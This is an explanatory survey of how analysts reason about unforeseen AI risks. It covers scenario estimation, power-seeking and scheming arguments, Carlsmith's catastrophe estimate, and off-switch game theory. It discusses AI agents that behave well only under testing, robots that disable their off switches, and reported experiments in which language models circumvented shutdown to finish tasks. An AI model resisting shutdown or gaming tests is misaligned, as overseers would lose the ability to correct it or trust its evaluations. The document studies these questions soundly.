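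Carpenter and colleagues also argue for keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters separate. A frightening story can make a disaster seem likely, and underwriters who did not write the story may be more willing to give the disaster a very low probability. The process could therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. This depends on the underwriters being the calmer group. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the case where the underwriters are not calmer.

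These results follow largely from the assumptions. The model measures the other analyst's error against the estimate from the exercise rather than the true risk. It also assumes that this analyst cannot judge imagined events better than the speculators. It allows underwriters to misjudge a loss, but assumes that their errors average out to zero, and nobody can check that assumption for events that have never happened. If the underwriters estimate that the grid attack would happen once in 200 years when the true figure is once in 20,000, the analyst who ignored it would be much closer to the truth.

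The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters after someone finds a new weakness, and that damage to a power grid can spread to other systems. They add that an AI system working against its overseers might favour harms that humans have not imagined. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for people to share what they have learned.

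The estimate never includes the third group, the unimagined catastrophes. Each new scenario removes one event from this group, but nobody knows how many remain, and new technology may add more. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have imagined many catastrophes may become overconfident and underestimate the rest. They offer a mathematical model but report no field trial, and they think the best way to find out whether the process is useless would be to try it.

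### Revising beliefs after a discovery

People who think of a new scenario must also decide how to revise the probabilities they had before. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called *reverse Bayesianism*. When Bayesians learn that a possibility is false, they remove it and scale up the probabilities of the others, keeping the ratios between them the same. Under reverse Bayesianism, people who discover a new possibility should scale down the probabilities of the old ones to make room for it, again keeping the ratios the same.

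The assessors gave a new system a 97% chance of causing no harm, a 2% chance of a data leak and a 1% chance of a costly outage. Someone then points out that the system might sabotage other software, and the assessors give this a probability of 10%. The old figures shrink to 87.3%, 1.8% and 0.9%, so a leak is still twice as likely as an outage. Like the food inspector, the assessors have to choose the 10% themselves, because the rule does not supply it.

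The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he then sees her going into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair rather than just being friends. Someone else then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He should now find an affair less likely relative to friendship, even though he had already considered both.

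The same thing can happen with the company's AI agent. After 60 clean tests, the company gave the careless hypothesis a probability of about 1.2%, because a careless agent would pass all the tests only 4.6% of the time. Suppose an engineer now points out that some careless agents might recognise a test and take more care during it. If half of them did so and never made an error in a test, a careless agent would pass about 52% of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.046). With the original prior of 20%, the probability that the agent is careless becomes

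(0.2 × 0.52) / (0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.94) ≈ 0.12

The expected value of full access falls from 8.7 to about −3.4, below the roughly 3.6 for restricted access, so the company should restrict access again. If it had kept its old ratio of roughly 80 to 1 in favour of the reliable agent, it would have missed the need for this change.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could fairly reply that, in this calculation, the ratio between the priors is still four to one and the company only had to reinterpret its evidence. But this means that people cannot simply scale down their current beliefs. They have to work out which of their earlier conclusions the new possibility undermines, because the rule does not determine which ones.

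### Choosing a plan without the estimate

*Robust decision-making*, a method associated with RAND, reduces the need for these probabilities. Analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail. In a conventional analysis, they would first estimate how likely each future is and then look for the best plan.

Planners often test a plan by running a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions. A statistical program then searches the results for the combinations of assumptions that cause the plan to fail, and the planners use these to improve the plan or compare it with others. Researchers have used the method in planning for climate change and water supplies, where experts who disagree about the future may still agree that one plan would handle it better than another.

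One way to compare plans is by *regret*, the difference between a plan's result and the best result any available plan could have achieved in the same circumstances. Suppose the company adds the missing column, for an agent that behaves well only during tests. Suppose it also adds a third plan, which is to extend access in stages and monitor the agent at each stage.

| | Agent is reliable | Agent is careless | Agent behaves well only in tests | Largest regret |
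|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | +10 | −100 | −100 | 101 |
| Restricted access | +4 | +1 | −5 | 6 |
| Staged access | +8 | −3 | −10 | 5 |

The worst-case rule would choose restricted access, whose worst result is −5. Staged access has the smallest maximum regret, because it does tolerably well against the two bad agents and gives up little if the agent is reliable. The difference between 5 and 6 is too small to settle the matter, so the company might ask what it would have to believe to prefer one plan to the other. With these figures, staged access has the higher expected value whenever the agent has more than about a 56% chance of being reliable, however the remaining probability is split between the other two types. Judging whether the chance is above 56% is easier than estimating it exactly.

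The company could make this comparison without knowing how likely an agent is to behave well only in tests, but someone first had to think of that possibility and add a column for it to the table. Staged access may still reduce a harm that nobody has listed if monitoring detects the harm while the company can still withdraw the agent's access.

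## How do arguments for AI catastrophe handle what is unknown about future systems?

The hypothetical company could test its agent before choosing a plan, but people who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity are mostly concerned with systems that nobody has built yet. Some of them look for conclusions that hold for almost any goal a system might have. Others divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate a probability for each. A few argue that we can predict the outcome without being able to predict the path to it.

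### Reasoning about unknown goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an extremely intelligent system could have no goal except making paperclips, because high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. He still thought some of its behaviour would be predictable. His *instrumental convergence thesis*, published in 2012, is that some things would help an agent reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples were preserving itself, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would benefit from more computers, and might treat people as a threat or as raw material.

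The instrumental convergence thesis rests on an inference from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that although money would help him achieve many of his goals, he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

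One reply is that gaining power would take a superintelligent system much less effort than it takes a person. Gallow answers in *Instrumental Divergence* that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks of gaining power will be small is assuming something about the system's goals, which were supposed to be unknown.

### What "most" counts in the power-seeking theorem

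*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of Bostrom's thesis into a theorem. Its model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves through a fixed set of states and its actions determine how likely each next state is. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. The paper defines a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions.

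Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leaves it in the state "off" forever, or stay on and settle in state A or state B. It maximizes its long-run average reward. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. The 3 goes to "off" in two of them and to A or B in the other four, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for four of the six reward functions. If the agent had 1,000 states to settle in instead of two, avoiding shutdown would be optimal for 1,000 out of every 1,001 reward functions.

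Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking one reward function, listing every version of it that results from reassigning its rewards among states, and counting each version equally. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many versions favour an option as favour its alternative if the option's long-run possibilities include a copy of the alternative's. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

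Turner and colleagues note that their theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas real systems rarely learn optimal policies and usually see only part of their surroundings. The move that leads to more power is also not always likely to be optimal. In one of their small environments, it is optimal with a probability of one third when rewards are random. They say explicitly that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power.

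A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result from optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. It still counts the agent's possible settings, and that count does not show which setting a developer will produce.

### Whether a count of goals is a probability

Counting each reward function once does not show that they are all equally likely. In the example with 1,000 other states, suppose training made "off" 1,000 times as likely as any other single state to receive the highest reward. The chance that the agent would avoid shutdown would then be 50%, although the count would still be 1,000 to 1. Turner and colleagues accept that some reward functions may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but they reply that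 it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's goals are a random draw from all possible goals, and finds that little follows about what it would choose. If the agent faces a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The agent's liking for a guaranteed outcome could be anywhere in a wide range. Its liking for an even gamble between two outcomes is the average of two such numbers, and the spread of that average is only about 0.71 times as large. The gamble is therefore less likely than a guaranteed outcome to be the best or the worst of the three options.

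Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. The second resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. This is partly because he lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome. For example, an agent that values the act of calculating pi might not want to stop to seize more computers. He thinks these biases only weakly support Bostrom's conclusion.

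Other philosophers disagree about how much of the instrumental convergence thesis is true. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he says people often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the thesis is least informative about weak systems, which are the ones people can test safely.

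A related dispute concerns *scheming*, in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith considered the argument that training is likely to produce a schemer because far more goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would not. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that, by similar reasoning, neural networks should fail on new data, since far more mathematical functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than fit them and succeed. Yet trained networks often do well on new data.

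Defenders answer that networks do well on new data because researchers spent years learning how to make them, and that nobody has comparable experience with scheming. Some also drop the strict counting argument and claim only that many different goals would lead to good behaviour in training, so developers cannot tell which one they have produced. This version is easier to defend, but it supports uncertainty about the goal rather than a high probability of a bad one.

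Experiments have shown that training can produce the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He argues that such cases involve very simple systems and fall far short of the disregard for people that a catastrophe would require. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is only weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do, because a system that was hiding its goals would give the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges that such systems would have a reason to deceive people.

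### Multiplying the probabilities of six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out one argument step by step. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. An *existential catastrophe* is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which need not mean extinction. The table gives his first estimate of each premise's probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

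| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
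| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes in the probabilities of the premises can produce a revision this large. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives a result of about 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives about 2%. Carlsmith's low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He called his numbers unstable and said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

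Dividing a claim into steps can also bias the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls one version of this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. If people give each step 90% because they hesitate to go higher, the whole claim gets a probability of 53% with six steps and 28% with twelve, even if the twelve steps describe the same events in more detail.

When people estimate the chance of each step, they may also fail to take the earlier steps fully into account. Suppose that keeping AI under control is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if control is easy. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, which makes the other two more likely. The correct probability of all three is 0.5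 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%.

Carlsmith knew about both problems. He wrote a version with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. But when an argument has fewer premises, a single vague one can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

Each factor is also uncertain, and people disagree about how to combine the uncertainties. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that an average is misleading when the plausible values differ by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%. Suppose two equally plausible models put the risk at 10% and 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%. Someone who gives each model a 50% chance of being right and has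 to act on a single probability should use 5%. The geometric mean is closer to describing a typical model, which can leave out most of the danger.

Carlsmith's premises allow for some unforeseen events. The fifth does not specify how the systems would disempower people, so a method that nobody has thought of would still count. But together the premises describe only one kind of catastrophe, and he does not count cases in which people use AI to seize power for themselves. Even for the kind he covers, he calls his figure a lower bound, because people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity or release them by accident. He suggests adding a percentage point or two to account for this, an adjustment he describes as "especially unprincipled".

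Carlsmith also saw reasons why his estimate might be too high. Detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered, and most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it. He tried to adjust his figures for this but found it difficult. An incomplete list of steps can therefore make an estimate too low or too high, and he had no record of similar cases to help him correct it.

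### Predicting the end without the path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separate hard predictions from easy ones. A weak chess player cannot predict the moves of a strong computer program but can predict who will win. In the same way, they predict that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone but do not claim to know when or how. They tell a detailed story of how it might happen, but only as an illustration.

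Developers do not write the goals of modern AI systems by hand. They train a system until it behaves well, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the resulting preferences will match the intended ones only loosely. The two compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but people invented contraception. It also gave people a taste for sugar, which supplied energy, but people now make sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI with equally unexpected preferences would kill people as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

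The chess comparison shows how such a prediction can be sound. Under the usual rating system, the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. The formula says nothing about moves, but the ratings come from many earlier games under the same rules. The program's designers also built it to beat its opponent.

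There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligent AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that there would be one. Their prediction doesn't rely on a list of methods, so it allows for methods nobody has imagined. However, it assumes the claims about instrumental convergence and training, so objections to those claims apply here too. A system could be much more capable than people and still not harm them if it gave enough weight to their welfare.

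Critics also attack the comparison with evolution. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to guide the evolution of humans, whereas people can control much of how they build an AI system. He adds that this control may not be enough, and that comparisons between evolution and machine learning are in some ways discouraging.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute. In 2026 other researchers tried to supply clear premises by writing the argument out as a safety case. The demand for a test is harder to meet in full, because nobody would be left to record the result if the prediction came true. But researchers can test some of the steps, such as whether current training methods give systems preferences that their developers did not intend, and whether this becomes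 more or less common as the systems improve. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the results of such tests should get worse, or at least not reliably improve. If they would be just as confident whatever the results were, the complaint would be justified.

### Checking the routes to extinction one by one

A 2025 RAND study examined specific ways AI might kill everyone. Its lead author discusses the study in an essay for a general audience, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025). According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found that AI could possibly cause human extinction but that it would be extremely difficult. They thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely routes and considered pandemics a bigger threat. Extinction is a demanding standard, since a disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive.

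The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that once people had lost control to an AI, they would probably never regain it. The AI could then take as long as it liked, so people who survived a first disaster would not necessarily be safe. It could order some people to make weapons, perhaps under a false pretext, and use them against the rest.

This reply identifies a real gap in any study that treats each route as a single event, but it assumes that people have already lost control. The RAND study is more useful for deciding what to protect than for estimating the total risk. It suggests that defences against pandemics deserve particular attention, but ruling out some routes does not rule out those missing from the list. It also does not directly contradict Carlsmith's estimate, which includes futures where people survive but have permanently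 lost power.

### Whether governments should use the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use these estimates because forecasters have no sound way to derive them. Forecasters cannot rely on past frequencies because there is no suitable group of similar events, which Knight also required for a measurable risk. They also lack an established theory for calculating the risk, of the kind used for an asteroid on a known orbit. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement.

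Checking forecasts of AI catastrophe against events can take decades and still barely show which forecaster was more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2070 a 1% chance and another gives it a 10% chance. If none happens by then, the first gave that result a probability of 99% and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities. Hickman, who discloses at the start that she works for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. She regards them as an addition to scenarios and other forms of advice. A good record on near-term progress makes a forecaster more credible, but it cannot settle the dispute over whether that skill carries over to unprecedented catastrophes.

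Another reply is that unreliable estimates cannot justify complacency either. If nobody can show whether the risk is 10% or negligible, a government still has to decide what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to rely on evidence while acknowledging unknown unknowns, and they do not recommend ignoring the risk.

How precise a risk estimate has to be depends on the policy. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion and considers a measure that would halve the risk. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile as long as the risk is above 0.02%, and Carlsmith's entire range of 1% to 40% is above that. If it costs $5 trillion, the risk would have to be above 10%, which is inside his range, so the estimates don't establish whether the measure is worthwhile. In both cases the government also needs to know whether the measure would halve the total risk,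 including the risk from dangers nobody has listed.

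## Does a machine's uncertainty about human wishes keep it safe?

The arguments about power-seeking mostly concern machines that treat their goals as settled. Such a machine has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He and his colleagues suggested building machines that are unsure what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. In a simple mathematical model, such a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off, but only if it considers that the person might be right to do so.

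### Assistance games

An *assistance game* has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same payoff. The payoff measures how well the result satisfies the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities for what they might be and updates these probabilities by watching what she does. If she pushes away a cup of sweet coffee, the robot should raise the probability that she prefers coffee without sugar.

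In the more traditional approach, designers write down an objective and the machine maximises it. Making the machine uncertain about the objective affects what it does only if it can learn something from people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) points out that a machine that cannot learn more about its objective may as well maximise the average of the possible objectives.

### Why an uncertain robot would leave its switch alone

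In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U but the robot does not, and U may be negative. The robot has three choices. It can act immediately, which includes disabling its off switch or otherwise bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

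| Robot's choice | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Acting is worth E[U], the expected value of U. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so the result of deferring is always the larger of U and 0. Before the robot knows her decision, deferring is therefore worth

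E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average cannot be smaller than the average of U, or smaller than 0, which means that

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to a rational human is never worse for the robot than acting without approval or switching itself off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U, the action's value to the human, could be either positive or negative.

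Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot gains from deferring only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning hit the switch half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision.

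### Human mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1, the value of acting, when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The robot is so unsure about U that it should defer even to someone only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

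The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human must be for it to defer. If the robot gave the harmful case a probability of 5% instead of 30%, acting would be worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5 − 10.5e, so it would defer only if e were below about 0.095. Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

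People make some kinds of mistakes more often than others. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of human error and any belief about U, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is harmful, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. (The main formula contains a misprint, but the proof has the correct version.) When the robot would otherwise act, it should defer if the expected harm the human prevents is greater than the expected benefit she blocks by mistake.

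A person who catches only half of harmful actions and blocks 5% of good ones prevents 3 of the 6 points of expected harm and blocks 0.35 of the 7 points of expected benefit. Deferring to her is therefore worth 1 + 3 − 0.35 = 3.65. Someone who approves everything prevents no harm and blocks no benefit, so deferring to that person is worth 1, the same as acting.

### A harm the robot does not consider

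Without the −20 case among its hypotheses, the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting and deferring to a perfect human are then both worth 10, so the robot has no reason to prefer deferring. If it thinks the human decides wrongly even 1% of the time, deferring is worth 9.9 and the robot should disable the switch.

The action still has a 30% chance of losing 20 points, so acting is really worth 1 and deferring to her is worth about 6.9. If she reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake, because none of its hypotheses gives her a good reason to press it. A prior of zero has the same effect here as it did in the food inspector's case, where the missing hypothesis was about her test strips.

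Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can cause this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its value is +2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which gives +2 or +54. Both values are positive, so nothing the human could tell this robot about θ would make shutting down look better, and it ignores her instruction to shut down.

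The sign error and the harmful value of θ occur together in 5% of cases. These cases lower the human's average result by 2.5 points, which is more than the other cases can make up, since their best possible result is +2.

Carey tries several repairs. Programming the robot to obey every shutdown instruction works in the simplest version of the game, but fails if the robot can avoid situations where the human could give one. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. Making shutdown exactly as rewarding as continuing lets small side effects decide what happens. The robot would avoid shutdown if it could gain slightly by using the button's parts for something else, but not if avoiding the button took slightly more effort.

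None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey accepts that the theorem would apply if the designers had made no errors. They could try to guard against errors by giving the robot a wider range of hypotheses, but he argues that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can do Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values.

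In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produces the most value when it is exactly as uncertain about human wishes as the evidence warrants. Making it more uncertain strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful to the human, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Another option is to test the robot's model of the human. Milli and colleagues proposed a robot that obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replies that a robot that can detect only some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has an error it can't detect. He would prefer shutdown to depend on a weaker assumption, such as that one small, verified piece of software works, rather than on all the robot's beliefs being right.

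### A robot that has finished learning

Yudkowsky described a problem he called *fully updated deference*. The robot defers because it expects to learn something from the human's decision. Once it has learned everything it can from her and from other sources, her objection gives it no new information, so it will act on its own best estimate even if she wants it to stop.

The robot may stop deferring even earlier if it can learn about U from something other than the human's decision, which is its only source of information about U in the original game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and only then decide whether to act. In the example, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 7 − 1.3 = 5.7. Disabling the switch and then working out U for certain from records of her past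 choices, if the robot could do so, would be worth 7. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where else the robot can get information as well as on how accurate its confidence is.

A defender can reply that nobody would need to switch off a robot that really knew U, because it would never choose a harmful action. *The Veto Variable* also describes a supporting result by Milli and colleagues. If people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that always follows their literal orders.

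The reply works only if the robot has learned the right preferences. The robot loses its reason to defer as it becomes confident, whether or not it is correct. A Bayesian reasoner can become almost certain of one of its hypotheses even when all of them are false. Carey makes this point about his faulty robots, whose beliefs do not converge on the truth. The people in charge would therefore have to find the error while the robot is still uncertain enough to defer to them.

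Human wishes also change, so a robot might never finish learning about them. Even then, it would defer to people only when asking them was better than the other ways of finding out what they want.

### Unequal information

The human in the original game knows everything she needs to make the decision, but people who use AI systems often know less than the system about what it is doing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases the robot's best choice can be to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same result.

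In one example, a human asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows her computer's operating system version, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The human does not know which kind of code the assistant has, so if the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. Their average score is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

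Surprisingly, a robot can defer less to a human who is better informed. In a second example, the operating system has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and only one of the six combinations of version and code is disastrous. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average score is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should ask about one kind of code and run the other without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. With the extra digit, they can avoid the disastrous combination and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant does not always ask.

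The human gets a higher score in both examples when the assistant defers less, so less deference is not obviously a problem. Garber and colleagues answer that the score may leave out some of what she cares about. She might then prefer an assistant that always asks, even if her score were lower.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can report everything it has observed can always defer without lowering the score. In the first example, it only needs to say "legacy" or "modern". The human can then run the code in exactly the two cases where it works, for an average score of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. However, if the assistant can report only part of what it has observed, letting it report a larger part may make it defer less.

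Garber and colleagues constructed these examples to show what is possible, and do not say how often similar cases arise in practice. Their model also assumes that asking has no downside. In the off-switch example with a perfect human, the robot gains 6 points by deferring, so it should act without asking if interrupting her would lose more than 6 points.

### Whether the robot values the answer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons to doubt that uncertainty always leads a robot to defer: AI agents might not value learning, and those that do might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

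The first reason matters because the theorem applies to robots that maximise expected value, and a robot that followed the worst-case rule would behave differently. If the human could make a mistake, the worst result of deferring would be −20, the same as for acting, while switching off would give 0. The robot would switch itself off even if she made only one mistake in a million decisions, because the worst case is the same however unlikely a mistake is. Designers could avoid this by building a robot that maximises expected value, if they could control how it makes decisions.

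The second reason would apply to that robot too. The robot decides whether to defer by estimating how often the human is wrong, and its estimate may be wrong. Suppose she errs 5% of the time but the robot believes she errs 50% of the time. Deferring to her is actually worth 6.35, but the robot values it at 0.5, so it chooses to act, which is worth 1. It is uncertain about her preferences, as the theorem requires, but it underestimates how reliably her decisions reveal them.

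A designer could try to correct the estimate with more data about the human's decisions. This would help only if the robot interpreted the data correctly, and some sound choices look like mistakes.

### Options that people cannot rank

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a human first tells a robot which option she prefers in a series of comparisons. The robot uses her answers to estimate her preferences and then decides whether to act, defer or do nothing. The researchers prove that if she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is certain about her preferences will never find it best to defer.

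In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned a human's preferences from 30 comparisons that contained some errors. It never deferred to the human when it kept only a single best estimate of those preferences, as an ordinary neural network does, but it sometimes did when it kept track of its uncertainty. Rough calculations of that uncertainty led to much the same decisions as more exact ones.

Their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), considers what happens when people cannot rank two options. If one phone is faster and another more private, a buyer may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. Decision theorists call such preferences *incomplete*. Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers is better without letting them say that they cannot choose. Someone who cannot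 choose may pick at random and pick differently next time, which the robot will interpret as a mistake.

Suppose a person cannot rank the options in 40% of comparisons and tosses a coin for those, but answers the rest consistently. If she answers every question twice, she will reverse about 20% of her answers. Suppose a robot assumes that every question has a right answer and that she errs at a constant rate e. It would expect her to reverse a fraction 2e(1 − e) of her answers, so it would conclude that e is about 11%, although she has made no mistakes. The robot that gave the harmful case a 5% probability, and would defer only if e were below 9.5%, would no longer defer to her.

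Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot choose, and having the robot learn several measures of value instead of one. The robot then treats an option as better only if the measures do not conflict. They prove that if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, neither acting nor doing nothing is better in this sense than deferring to the human.

This result is weaker than the original theorem because deferring might be better on one measure than acting but worse on another, which would leave the robot undecided. Benavoli and colleagues expect that a robot with several measures to learn would be more uncertain and therefore defer more often, but they do not prove it.

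### A shutdown command that nothing can outweigh

The second half of their proposal concerns the robot's response to an explicit command. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and should take priority over what a user writes. The experiments show that the problem can occur in real models, but they do not test the off-switch theorem, because these models were not designed as players in an assistance game.

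In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about how hard it is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and is otherwise competent. The theorems show that agents meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

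The difficulty arises partly because a robot can trade ordinary utilities off against each other. If obeying a shutdown command is worth 1,000 points, the robot will disobey to finish a task worth 1,001. If obedience is worth a million points, the robot will still disobey for a task worth more. Rewarding the robot for being shut down, whether or not anyone has asked for it, gives it a reason to cause its own shutdown.

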